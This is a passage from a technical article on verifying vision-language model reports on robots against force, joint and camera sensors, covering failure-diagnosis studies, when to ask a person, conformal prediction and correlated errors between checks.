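- **Placement failures:** the robot can't put the object down properly because the container is closed, full or out of reach.

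For each type of failure, they trained small classifiers to predict the cause from either images or force data. The force data consisted of wrist force and torque, gripper opening and force, and the time when a sudden change in force indicated a slip. High accuracy shows that the information is present, unless the classifier has found a shortcut. The researchers therefore required every score to pass these checks:

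1. **Shuffle.** They trained the classifier again with the causes randomly mixed up. If it still beat chance, information about the answer was leaking in some other way.
2. **Transfer.** They tested it on camera angles and scene appearances missing from its training data. It failed if it lost more than 25% of its lead over chance.
3. **Separation.** Training and test attempts had to come from different simulation runs, so that near-copies could not appear in both.

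| Failure | Evidence | Accuracy | Always choosing the commonest cause | Accuracy in a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Force data | 0.986 | 0.347 | 0.950, other degrees of severity |
| Grasp | Images | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.506, new camera angles |
| Detection | Images | 0.910 | 0.315 | 0.813, new camera angles |
| Placement | Images | 0.998 | 0.397 | 0.605, new camera angles |

The placement classifier had the highest score but was the least trustworthy. One of the causes moved the container, so the classifier could do well by learning where the container appeared in the image. From new camera angles, it lost about 65% of its lead over chance, while the detection classifier lost only 16%. Evening out the image contrast didn't remove the shortcut. A builder who tested only from the original camera positions would have chosen the placement classifier as the best.

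The two grasp scores support conclusions of different strength. A classifier scored 0.986 at finding the cause in the simulated force data, so the data must contain it. The 0.545 is the best result from five image classifiers, including a large pretrained vision network and a small video network trained for the task. Another method might do better, so Pathak and Krishna describe it as a plateau, not a limit.

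They also explain how much of the contrast came from their own design. The simulator uses grip strength, weight and friction in its physics but never draws them, while a missing object or dim light is visible by design. Images were therefore bound to reveal more about detection failures than about grasp failures. The simulated images also lacked clues that a real camera might catch, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load. The design did not determine how much information the force data would contain, or which scores would hold up in the transfer check.

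The force result passed some demanding tests. Classifiers scored at least 0.95 when trained only on mild problems and tested on severe ones, or the reverse. When the researchers compared only attempts with equally strong disturbances, accuracy was 0.97. But the study used one simulator and one scripted way of moving, so a builder can't assume the 0.986 result will carry over to a real arm.

### What VLMs did with the same evidence

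Pathak and Krishna then gave the failures to six open VLMs. Each model received eight images, was told that the attempt had failed, and had to choose a cause. In one version it could also answer "cannot be determined". On grasp failures, no model did better than always choosing the most common cause, which is unsurprising given how little the images revealed. On detection failures, the images contained the answer, but the best model was right only 42% of the time, even when it had to name a cause. According to the abstract, accuracy from images never beat the baseline of always choosing the most common cause, but two models did beat it on detection failures when they had to name a cause, by three and four attempts out of 36.

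Force data helped some of the models. The researchers turned the measurements into ten lines of text, with peak and average forces, changes in the gripper's opening and the start of any slip. The table shows correct answers out of 35 grasp failures, calculated from the published accuracies. Always choosing the most common cause would give 14 correct answers.

| Model | Images | Force text | Images and force text |
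|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11 | 10 | 18 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| InternVL3-8B | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Pixtral-12B | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 | 19 | 11 |

With force text alone, four of the six models beat the baseline, but only by two to five correct answers, and chance typically shifts such a count by about three. Their improvement of five to eight answers over images is more convincing. Even the best result is far below the classifier's 0.986, partly because a ten-line summary omits detail. For a robot with enough labelled failures, a small classifier trained on force data may therefore be a better check than a VLM given the same data as text.

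Whether the models answered or abstained was a poor guide to what the images contained. Qwen2.5-VL chose "cannot be determined" for every grasp failure when that option was last on the list, but in only 3% to 6% of cases when it was first. With that option first, the model picked the second option in 33 of 35 cases. Anyone who wants to treat "cannot be determined" as no verdict should first check whether the model still chooses it when the answers are reordered.

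The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. In the version that allowed the answer "cannot be determined", Qwen2.5-VL gave its confidence as 50 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna therefore base their rule for when a robot should ask a person on measured accuracy instead of the model's stated confidence.

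The weak point was extracting facts from the images. When two of the models received the relevant fact about a detection failure as a sentence, they chose the right cause 90% and 100% of the time. This suggests a builder should have other software establish the facts first and use the VLM mainly to link them to an explanation.

### "The mug was slippery"

The kitchen robot's explanation resembles low friction, one of the three simulated causes. The other two, a weak grip and a heavy object, would also make the mug slide out of the fingers. A few measurements can narrow down the cause.

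Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of the mug, each with force *N*. The friction coefficient *μ* describes how well the surfaces grip each other. If the arm is accelerating upwards at *a*, the mug slips when

*m*(*g* + *a*) > 2*μN*.

At the moment when slipping starts, the two sides are about equal, so

*μ* ≈ *m*(*g* + *a*) / (2*N*).

The wrist sensor measures the load in the numerator and the gripper's force sensor measures *N*. If the 2.9 N mug starts to slip during a steady lift while each finger presses with 10 N, the friction coefficient is about 0.15, which is within the range of 0.05 to 0.30 that Pathak and Krishna used for slippery objects. If each finger presses with only 3 N, the coefficient is about 0.49, so the mug is not especially slippery and the grip was probably too weak.

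The software still needs a definition of "slippery". It could compare the estimate with earlier lifts of the same mug, since a mug that stayed in place under a 4 N grip yesterday and slipped under 10 N today has probably become wet or greasy. Many grippers can only estimate their force from the motor current. If the true force in the example could be anywhere from 5 to 15 N, the friction coefficient could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.29. The software should then give no verdict on a claim about a small change in friction.

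The recording can also contradict the explanation. If the fingers closed until they met, they never held the mug by its sides. If the wrist sensor never registered extra weight, the mug never left the counter. A sudden sideways force just before the slip suggests that the mug hit the kettle.

The 0.986 figure doesn't carry over directly to the kitchen, because the simulated grasp failures had only three possible causes and the classifier had to assign one of them. A real mug can also slip because the fingers caught its handle at an angle or because someone bumped the arm, and the classifier would still assign one of its three causes. Before using its answer to support "the mug was slippery", a builder needs a way to recognise recordings that fit none of the known causes.

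A second attempt does not always show why the first one failed. If the robot grips harder and succeeds, the first failure could have been due to a slippery mug or a grip that was too weak. Drying the mug and repeating the lift with the original grip would better distinguish these causes, but few robots can do that without help.

### False successes that joint motion hardly reveals

Force data worked so well for grasp failures because an object slipping out of a gripper changes the forces on the arm. Other failures leave less trace in the data. For example, when a peg ends up beside its socket, the arm may have moved almost exactly as planned, and a person may not notice the failure until later.

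*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied such cases with two simulated arms that passed a cube between them in one task and inserted a peg in the other. Bedi varied the friction and the objects' positions, and kept 500 attempts per task that a simple check of the robot's own motion had recorded as successes. The simulator's exact object positions showed that 48% of the cube transfers and 32% of the insertions had failed.

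One program then searched for the false successes using the arm's joint velocities over the whole attempt. Another used the object's position and size in the final camera image. The table gives results for 150 attempts per task held out from both programs' training.

| Task | Evidence | False successes caught | True successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint velocities | 97% | 3% |
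| Cube transfer | Camera image | 99% | 1% |
| Peg insertion | Joint velocities | 65% | 19% |
| Peg insertion | Camera image | 94% | 1% |

Joint velocities were nearly sufficient for checking reports on the cube task because the failures changed the load on the arm. They were much worse on the peg task, with a false acceptance rate of 35%. Adding force data made no measurable difference in either task.

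The simulation also favoured the joint measurements. It added no sensor noise, and the velocity differences that separated successes from failures were about one part in a thousand, which real joint sensors would probably fail to detect. The simulated controller also knew the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the arm's path contained information about how far the peg had been moved. Bedi therefore treats both joint-velocity figures as optimistic upper bounds.

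Bedi's study used a single random seed. Its motion summary left out the gripper's opening, so the study doesn't measure how well a direct test of the gripper would work. It also doesn't contradict the force results on grasp failures. Pathak and Krishna knew that the object had slipped and asked why, while Bedi asked whether the object had ended up in the right place. Force data can be excellent evidence of why an object slipped and still be nearly useless for checking where it ended up.

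Bedi's camera-based program caught 94% of the failed insertions, while the VLM judges in FailBench were poor at assembly, but the program had a much easier job. It learned from hundreds of examples of one task in one simulated scene, and it found the object by its colour. The VLMs had to judge real recordings of many different actions without such training. For a robot that repeats the same few tasks, a small program trained on the final camera image may therefore be a better completion check than a general VLM.

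### A robot that trusted its gripper too much

Joint and gripper readings can also mislead a robot. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a real arm controlled by π0, a vision-language-action model that receives camera images and the robot's joint state. The arm had to pick up a cup and put it somewhere else. The researchers made the gripper close too early, near the cup, so that the joint state resembled a successful grasp while the images showed that the gripper wasn't holding the cup. In 46 of 50 trials the robot carried on towards the goal without the cup, and in the other four it went back for it.

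When the researchers replaced the joint state with zeros, the robot went back in 33 of 50 trials. But its success rate in normal operation fell from 70% to 40%, so the joint state contained information it needed. Some of that fall may have occurred because π0 was trained with real joint states and zeros were an unfamiliar input.

The measurement may have been correct. If the fingers closed fully, the gap between them was narrower than a cup, and a simple test of its width could have detected that the cup was missing. But π0 behaved as if a closed gripper must be holding the cup. A check should compare the measured opening with the object's expected size and also use a camera to check the object's position.

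Li and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a separate VLM that describes the current stage of the task, for example that the robot isn't holding the object. Features from that description strengthen the visual part of π0's input. In ten real trials in which the cup fell during the movement, the modified robot succeeded eight times and the original four times. In simulated tasks with dropped, swapped or moved objects, average success rose from 36% to 59%, or to 62% with a larger VLM.

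### Finding when an attempt went wrong

Joint data are especially good for timing. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that opens too early at 13.7 seconds, causing a spill that only becomes visible at 16.4 seconds. A VLM that receives one image per second could easily miss the opening and attribute the failure to whatever the robot was doing when the spill appeared.

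ProTracer analyses a recording after the attempt ends. For each arm, it classifies the gripper as opening, closing or still, and the hand as moving or still. It divides the recording wherever this pattern changes and selects images around those points. Fixed rules turn the measurements between them into sentences about the gripper's opening, the hand's movement and its rotation. A VLM describes the selected images, and a second call combines these descriptions with the sentences into a diagnosis.

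Dong and colleagues removed each kind of input in turn to see what it contributed.

| Input | Start of failure found within 0.5 s | Correct type of failure | Correct verdict on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and joint data | 71% | 73% | 99% |
| Images only | 31% | 57% | 98% |
| Joint data only | 24% | 15% | 90% |

Joint data thus helped most in finding when the failure began, and images helped most in identifying its type. The form of the data also mattered. When the same VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received ordinary video frames, it found the start of the failure within half a second in 28% of cases. Adding the raw measurements as numbers raised this to 48%, still well below ProTracer's 71%.

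The verdicts on success are less impressive than they look. The published rates fit a test set of 406 failures and 49 successes, so always answering "failure" would be right 89% of the time, almost as often as the version that uses only joint data. The timing results may also favour ProTracer somewhat, because the people who marked the start of each failure could see the joint data as well as the video.

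A second set of 100 longer recordings is better balanced, with 57 failures and 43 successes. ProTracer classified 87% of them correctly, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 classified 88% correctly from video alone. But Gemini located the start of the failure to within half a second in only 15% of cases, compared with 40% for ProTracer. ProTracer may therefore add little for a developer who only needs to know whether a task succeeded, but finding the cause of a failure requires knowing when it began.

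ProTracer takes 40 to 60 seconds per analysis and costs about nine cents. This is acceptable for explaining an attempt afterward, but too slow for a check before the next movement. For the kitchen report, ProTracer could find when the mug started to slip and select the images from just before then.

### Using the gripper to decide when to ask a VLM

Gripper readings can also make a VLM's completion checks more reliable by indicating when to ask. A robot that asks every few seconds whether it has finished gives the VLM many chances to answer "yes" too early. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being a false "yes", the risk of at least one over 12 questions is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%, compared with 5% for a single question at the right moment. Errors on similar images are rarely independent, so the real increase is probably smaller, but extra questions never reduce the risk if one "yes"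 is enough to continue.

*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the gripper to time the questions. When a simulated household robot is picking something up, its software waits until the gripper has closed but its opening stays above zero. When the robot is putting something down, the software waits for the release. It then sends an image to the VLM and asks whether the required state is true.

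In one example, the robot had to pick up a trash can. A check at a fixed time, before the gripper had closed, produced a false "yes" because the trash can was visible to the head camera. The triggered check came later, when the gripper was holding something, and used the wrist camera.

On 12 simulated tasks, Choe and colleagues compared these triggers with a question every 10 seconds. The robot completed an average of 0.29 of the task goals with the triggers and about 0.16 without them, a 47% drop. These figures measure the whole robot's performance, not how many false answers the triggers prevented. In the trash can example, the better camera view may also have contributed.

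A trigger can fail to fire if the robot picks up a sheet of paper, because the gripper may close so far that the software never queries the VLM. The robot then keeps trying until its time runs out, and the software should record the result as unchecked. For an object with a known width, a builder can also make the trigger stricter. If a mug is 70 mm wide and the fingers stop 20 mm apart, the robot has probably caught the handle or a different object, and it should look again before using the VLM to check whether it is holding the mug.

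## Deciding what to do when report and sensors disagree

When the VLM reports "my gripper is empty" but the fingers have stopped 70 mm apart after a command to close, the control software has to choose the robot's next action. It has to make a similar choice when a check is inconclusive, for example because the kettle hides the mug.

| Choice | What the kitchen robot does | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
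| Act anyway | Starts the next movement | The report was false and the mistake is costly |
| Look again | Repeats the command to close and reads the width again | A jammed finger gives the same reading twice |
| Use another sensor | Measures the extra weight at the wrist | The object is too light to register |
| Ask a person | Shows a picture and asks whether the gripper holds anything | Nobody is nearby, or the answer is wrong |
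| Stop | Holds still and leaves the fingers as they are | The task stays unfinished, and the arm may be in someone's way |
| Report the disagreement | Shows a person both the claim and the reading | The reader can't tell which of them is right |

Repeating the sensor reading and measuring the weight take about a second, so it makes sense to try both before interrupting anyone. If they don't resolve the disagreement, the decision depends on how often such reports are true and how bad a mistake would be.

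### Precedence, voting and weighting

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is fixed precedence, in which one channel always overrules the others. For "my gripper is empty", a builder might let the finger width overrule the VLM. This rule is easy to test and works well as long as the chosen sensor is the better one in every situation the robot meets. It fails when that sensor breaks. If the fingers jam 70 mm apart, the robot will keep treating its gripper as full, even when camera images show it empty. The order also has to differ from claim to claim, since the finger width can't show whether the mug is on the tray.

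Majority voting lets two working channels overrule a faulty one. If three channels are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting counts reliable and unreliable channels equally. If one channel is wrong 2% of the time and the other two 30%, the majority is wrong 9.8% of the time, almost five times as often as the best channel alone.

Weighting by measured reliability avoids this problem. In the earlier invented example, half the grippers were empty, and the VLM reported "empty" for 90% of those and 30% of the others, the finger sensor for 90% and 10%. If the VLM reports "empty" and the sensor indicates the opposite, the odds that the gripper is empty are

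(0.9 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1/3,

which is a probability of 25%. The sensor wins here, but not by so much that a clear picture of an empty gripper couldn't change the result.

Software can repeat this calculation with every new picture. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, ask a VLM whether a fact is true, false or impossible to judge from the image. If *p* is the probability the VLM gives to "true", compared with "false", the odds change by the rule

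new odds = old odds × *p* / (1 − *p*).

When "impossible to judge" is the likeliest answer, the software sets *p* to 0.5 and the odds stay the same.

The multiplication is valid only if each picture adds independent evidence. Five nearly identical frames, each with a *p* of 80%, would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, although the robot has learned little more than it had after the first frame. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a moving average of the probabilities for repeated views, so five frames at 80% give at most 80%. Weights also go out of date when the lighting changes or a sensor fails.

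When channels disagree about whether a person is present, a builder should have the robot assume the more dangerous case instead of always trusting a particular sensor, so the arm stops if any channel detects a person. This causes more unnecessary stops. If three independent channels each give a false alarm in 2% of checks, together they will stop the arm unnecessarily in about 6% of checks.

### When asking a person pays

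Pathak and Krishna derive a rule for a robot that has failed and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. They measure costs in retries. The correct repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10, and the robot then still has to carry out the correct one, so the total is 11. If the diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the average cost of acting is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 11 = 11 − 10*p*.

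A question costs 3, because it interrupts someone. The simulated person names the correct cause in 80% of cases, gives an unhelpful answer in 15% and names a wrong cause in 5%. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The average cost of asking is therefore

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*.

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when *p* = 5 / 8.5, or about 59%. Below that, asking has the lower expected loss. If the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

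If the penalty for asking a question is *C* instead of 3, the threshold becomes (8 − *C*) / 8.5. The threshold is 82% for a penalty of 1 and 24% for a penalty of 6. With a penalty of 10, asking is never worthwhile.

The *p* in this rule is the robot's own accuracy, not the best accuracy its sensors would allow. Force data may contain the cause of almost every failed grasp, but a robot whose VLM identifies that cause only a third of the time should still ask if the penalty for a question is 3.

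Reading another sensor is a third option, to which Pathak and Krishna assign a penalty of 0.5. For the model Qwen2.5-VL, adding the force readings as text raised accuracy on grasp failures from 31% to 51%. The total penalty is then about 7.9 for acting on the images alone, 6.4 for reading the force data first, and 5.5 for asking. If the penalty for the question itself is raised to 6, the total for asking becomes 8.5, and reading the force data is the better choice. The same switch occurs for four of the six models tested. Adding the force text did not help the other two, so for them the reading would be wasted.

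None of the models followed the rule when they had to choose for themselves. Pathak and Krishna looked most closely at Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, which were right about a third of the time on grasp failures. For these two, the best policy was to ask every time when the penalty for asking was 1 or 3, and never when it was 6 or 10. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time whatever the penalty, as did Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano. InternVL3's rate of asking ranged only from 77% to 97%. Llama asked in 19% to 29% of cases, which wasted up to five retries per failure when the penalty was low. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11% to 89% of cases depending on how the prompt was worded, but it hardly responded to the penalty. When the prompt contained the rule, Cosmos-Reason2 applied it to its own confidence, which was always 100, so it seldom asked.

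The control software should therefore make this decision, using accuracy that the builder has measured on staged failures. A small test may be enough. If a model diagnoses 8 of 25 failures correctly, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 17% to 52%. If the penalty for asking a question is 3, the whole interval lies below the threshold and the robot should ask. If the penalty is 6, the threshold of 24% lies inside the interval, and the builder needs to test more failures to decide.

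The wording of the person's answer also affects whether a model picks the right cause. Four of the models picked it 70% to 81% of the time after asking a simulated person who answered in the words of the listed options. When the reply only hinted at the cause, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%, while the other two changed little. A robot can avoid much of this loss by showing the possible causes as buttons, including one for "none of these".

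The same reasoning applies to a doubtful claim, such as the report that the drawer is closed, which has an 8% chance of being wrong. If a collision wastes two minutes, moving without looking again loses about 10 seconds on average, while looking takes only two seconds, so the robot should look first. This calculation works for drawers and mugs. If a person could be injured, the arm should stop, because an injury can't be measured as lost time.

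### KnowNo and its guarantee

A builder who can't quantify how bad each mistake would be can instead set an acceptable error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robots That Ask For Help* with a system called KnowNo. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model gives each of the five.

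A method called conformal prediction then determines which options are likely enough to keep. It needs *N* example scenarios from the setting where the robot will work, each with a known correct answer. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score *q* at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *ε* is the acceptable error rate. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

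With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, *q* is the 341st score. If *q* is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If a person tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it might assign a probability of 45% to the plastic bowl and 40% to the metal bowl. Both stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the person means. It acts without asking only if exactly one option remains.

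KnowNo guarantees that the set contains the correct option at least 85% of the time. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. KnowNo still reached its target with GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two options regardless of their content, but it had to ask for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a better model.

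Ren and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about completed tasks by assuming that the person always picks the correct option, that the robot's movements succeed, and that the text describes the objects correctly. If a detector misses the metal bowl, the set may contain only one option, and the robot acts without asking. In their kitchen test, the target was 85% and the robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials, but it completed only 76% because some movements failed. Moving the robot to a different kitchen can also break the guarantee, because the examples no longer represent what the robot encounters.

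Even when every assumption holds, the 85% guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so it may not hold for those where a sensor contradicts the report. Out of 1,000 cases, the set may omit the correct option in up to 150. If a sensor contradicts the report in 200 cases, those 200 could include most of the 150. A builder who wants a guarantee for disputed claims has to calibrate on cases of that kind.

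### Estimating reliability from past mistakes

Many commercial VLMs return only text, so a robot can't read their option probabilities the way KnowNo does. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how reliable an answer is from the VLM's record on similar examples. Their robot must find the object an instruction refers to without confusing, say, disinfectant with hairspray.

The software stores labelled examples and whether the VLM was right about each. For a new request, it weights the examples by how similar they are in wording, in how well text and image match, and in appearance, then uses the weighted counts to calculate the probability that the VLM has marked the right object. The estimate distinguishes doubt due to the VLM's poor record on similar objects from doubt due to having hardly any similar objects in the set. With unfamiliar types of picture, the probability falls back towards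 the VLM's own prediction. A builder should therefore return no verdict when there are too few similar examples, even if the probability is high.

With the VLM Molmo on one set of photographs, using a record of past mistakes raised the share of objects found only from 78.3% to 79.6%. A score for how well the probabilities separate right from wrong objects rose much more, from 69.5 to 80.9. Asking Molmo about five slightly altered copies of each image raised that score to 82.5, and combining the two methods raised it to 88.3. The record is not clearly better than repeated questions, but it needs only one call to the VLM.

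Zhang and colleagues also ran 70 trials on a real Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with one arm. The versions that used these probabilities to decide when to ask or to clear obstacles succeeded significantly more often than GPT-5.1 choosing the actions by itself. Giving GPT-5.1 the same perception software didn't help, since its main error was choosing a wrong object instead of asking. The 70 trials came from only ten scenes with seven objects each, so the result is less certain than it would be with 70 separate scenes. In a test with simulated questions, the method was also more accurate than KnowNo for any given number of questions.

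Such an estimate is a good way for the kitchen robot to weight the VLM's claim about the mug. But it is based on other objects in other pictures, so it is not evidence about the mug itself.

### One odd frame or a real change

A VLM can give a different answer about the same drawer from one frame to the next, and a robot that makes a new plan each time will get little done. Azran and colleagues reduce this problem by planning for several possible states at once. In one simulated task, the VLM can't tell whether the robot is holding a book, so the plan has to work in both cases. The software chooses the most likely states until their combined probability reaches a threshold. It makes a new plan in three situations:

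- the combined probability of those states, updated after each action and picture, falls below the threshold,
- the next action would be unsafe in the states the plan allows for,
- the plan has ended without reaching the goal.

In the drawer example, a single odd frame does not set off the first trigger. Suppose the robot's plan requires a closed drawer, its belief that the drawer is closed is 95%, and the threshold is 75%. A frame in which the VLM gives "open" a probability of 70% lowers the belief to 89%. A second such frame lowers it to 78%, and a third to 60%, at which point the robot replans.

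Under Azran and colleagues' update rule, one very confident frame is enough to set off this trigger, although they describe it as a response to inconsistency that is both persistent and confident. A single frame in which the VLM gives "open" a probability of 99% lowers the belief from 95% to 16%. A builder can limit the effect of any one frame. If the software treats every probability above 80% as 80%, the belief falls to 83% after one such frame and to 54% after two.

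In simulated household tasks, this method completed 87% of simple tasks, 57% of medium ones and 67% of hard ones. A robot that treated the same VLM's answers as certain completed 40%, 21% and 0%, and it called its planner two to five times as often. The percentages fit groups of only 15, 14 and 9 tasks. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the triggers from the effect of planning for several states.

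### Letting a safety margin grow with a verdict's age

A VLM may take half a second to classify something beside the robot's arm as a box or a hand, and its next answer may be a second away. Until then, the robot has to act on the old answer, even though someone can reach in where the box was. If it trusts that answer, it may pass too close to a hand. Treating every object as a person reduces that risk, but the robot may then never get past a box.

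A compromise is a safety margin that widens as the verdict gets older. Let *p* be the probability of a person according to the latest verdict, *p*₀ a cautious default, *t* the verdict's age and *T* a time constant. The software then uses the probability

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ + (*p* − *p*₀) e^(−*t*/*T*)

and keeps the arm at a distance of, for example, 2 cm + 20 cm × *p*(*t*). With *p* = 5% after the answer "box", *p*₀ = 60% and *T* = 1 second, the margin is 3 cm at the moment the camera takes the picture. It is already 7 cm when the answer arrives half a second later, and 10 cm after one second. Without a new answer, it approaches 14 cm.

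The software has to count the age from when the picture was taken, because counting from the answer would leave out half a second of the margin's growth. The formula also needs an exception for people. After the answer "person", it would shrink the margin from about 21 cm towards 14 cm without any new evidence, so the software should keep the larger margin until a new picture shows that the person has left. These distances are examples, and a margin based on a VLM doesn't replace a laser scanner or other equipment certified for protecting people.

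### What to tell the person

A person reading the kitchen report needs to know which statements have evidence behind them. After the checks, the software could replace the VLM's paragraph with this:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| The drawer is closed | Contradicted. At 14:06 the depth camera measured the drawer front 40 mm out from the cabinet. |
| Nobody is near the arm | Not checked behind the arm. At 14:06 the camera showed nobody in front of it. |
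| The red mug is on the tray | Supported. At 14:06 the camera showed one red mug over the tray, with its base within 3 mm of the surface. |
| My gripper is empty | Supported. At 14:06 the fingers closed until they met, and there was no extra weight at the wrist. |
| My first attempt failed | Supported. At 14:03 the mug's weight disappeared from the wrist while the arm was still lifting. |
| It failed because the mug was slippery | Not checked. The robot has no record of how hard it gripped the mug. |

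A line below the table should explain what the robot is doing: "The arm has stopped. Please close the drawer and confirm that nobody is behind the arm."

The table lists the contradiction and the unchecked area first because they are why the arm has stopped. Each result includes a time, like the entries in a scene graph. The table should label an inconclusive check "checked, no verdict", because "not checked" might lead the reader to repeat it. A single confidence figure for the whole report would obscure the open drawer, because the other three statements are supported.

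A fixed template should produce this text. If a VLM rewrites the table as a friendly paragraph, it may leave out the words "not checked", and the report would again sound certain throughout.

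## When the report and its check make the same mistake

If the report and a sensor disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If both make the same mistake, they agree, and the software marks a false claim as supported. How often this happens depends on whether their errors are independent.

### The cost of assuming independence

The errors of a report and a check are independent if an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the report is wrong about a claim, and *p*₂ the probability that the check is wrong. With independent errors, both are wrong with probability *p*₁*p*₂. In general,

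P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *r* is the correlation between the errors. This is just the definition of a correlation coefficient, rearranged. For independent errors *r* is 0, and it is 1 if the report and the check always go wrong on the same claims. When a claim can only be true or false, two wrong verdicts are the same verdict, so they count as agreement.

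The table shows the effect when each is wrong 10% of the time.

| *r* | Both wrong | Wrong reports that the check catches | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

As *r* rises from 0 to 1, the share of claims on which the VLM and the check agree rises from 82% to 100%. A builder who chooses the check that agrees with the VLM most often may therefore be choosing the one that shares most of its mistakes.

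Even a moderate correlation *r* between the report's and the check's errors can be the worst possible case. If the report is wrong 10% of the time and the check only 2%, *r* can't exceed 0.43. It reaches that limit when the check errs only on wrong reports. The check then misses 20% of the wrong reports, ten times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

The earlier mug calculation assumed that the detector draws a box in 5% of the cases where the VLM reports a mug that isn't there. The rate may be much higher if both models mistake the same jar for a mug. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 40%. Out of 1,000 claims, the detector then confirms 765 true ones and 40 false ones, so the chance of error after agreement rises from 0.6% to 5%. A missing box also becomes weaker evidence that the mug is absent. The unconfirmed claims now include 135 true ones and 60 false ones, so the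 mug exists in 69% of these cases instead of 59%.

### Where shared errors come from

A shared camera or calibration is the easiest cause to find. Suppose the camera's software freezes and keeps delivering the last image. The VLM reports that nobody is near the arm, and a separate person detector finds nobody either. Both outputs match the image, but somebody has walked up to the arm since the camera took it.

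Two models with separate cameras can still share training images or a visual encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into numbers. If many of those images showed glass jars with handles under the label "mug", both models will probably mistake such a jar for a mug.

A shared prompt or label can also cause errors. A kitchen's stock list might call the sugar jar a "mug". If the VLM has the list in its prompt and the detector searches for the names on it, both are likely to identify the jar as a mug. Asking a second VLM "Is the red mug safely on the tray?" also hints at the first one's answer.

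The report and the check may also share a definition. If a builder writes "on means less than 5 cm above" into the VLM's prompt and uses the same limit in the depth test, both will count a mug as on the tray when the gripper is holding it 3 cm above, even if the camera and both programs are working perfectly.

Finally, a scene can be hard for every channel, even if the channels have no part in common. Suppose the report and the check are each wrong in 2.5% of easy scenes and 40% of hard ones, such as a drinking glass in dim light, and that one scene in five is hard. Each is then wrong 10% of the time overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of scene, both are wrong in

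0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25%

of all scenes, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.25. When they agree in an easy scene, the chance of error is below 0.1%, but in a hard scene it is 31%. The average conceals this difference, so a robot that can recognise a hard scene, for example by measuring the light, should demand more evidence there.

### Evidence from programs and language models

John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions from one specification, then ran each version on a million test inputs. The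 individual programs were very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two of them failed together, far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both models with newer ones may therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining errors more independent.

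The usual remedy of asking several models and taking a vote helps less than expected. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. However large *k* becomes, the result never exceeds 1/*r*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent voters of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

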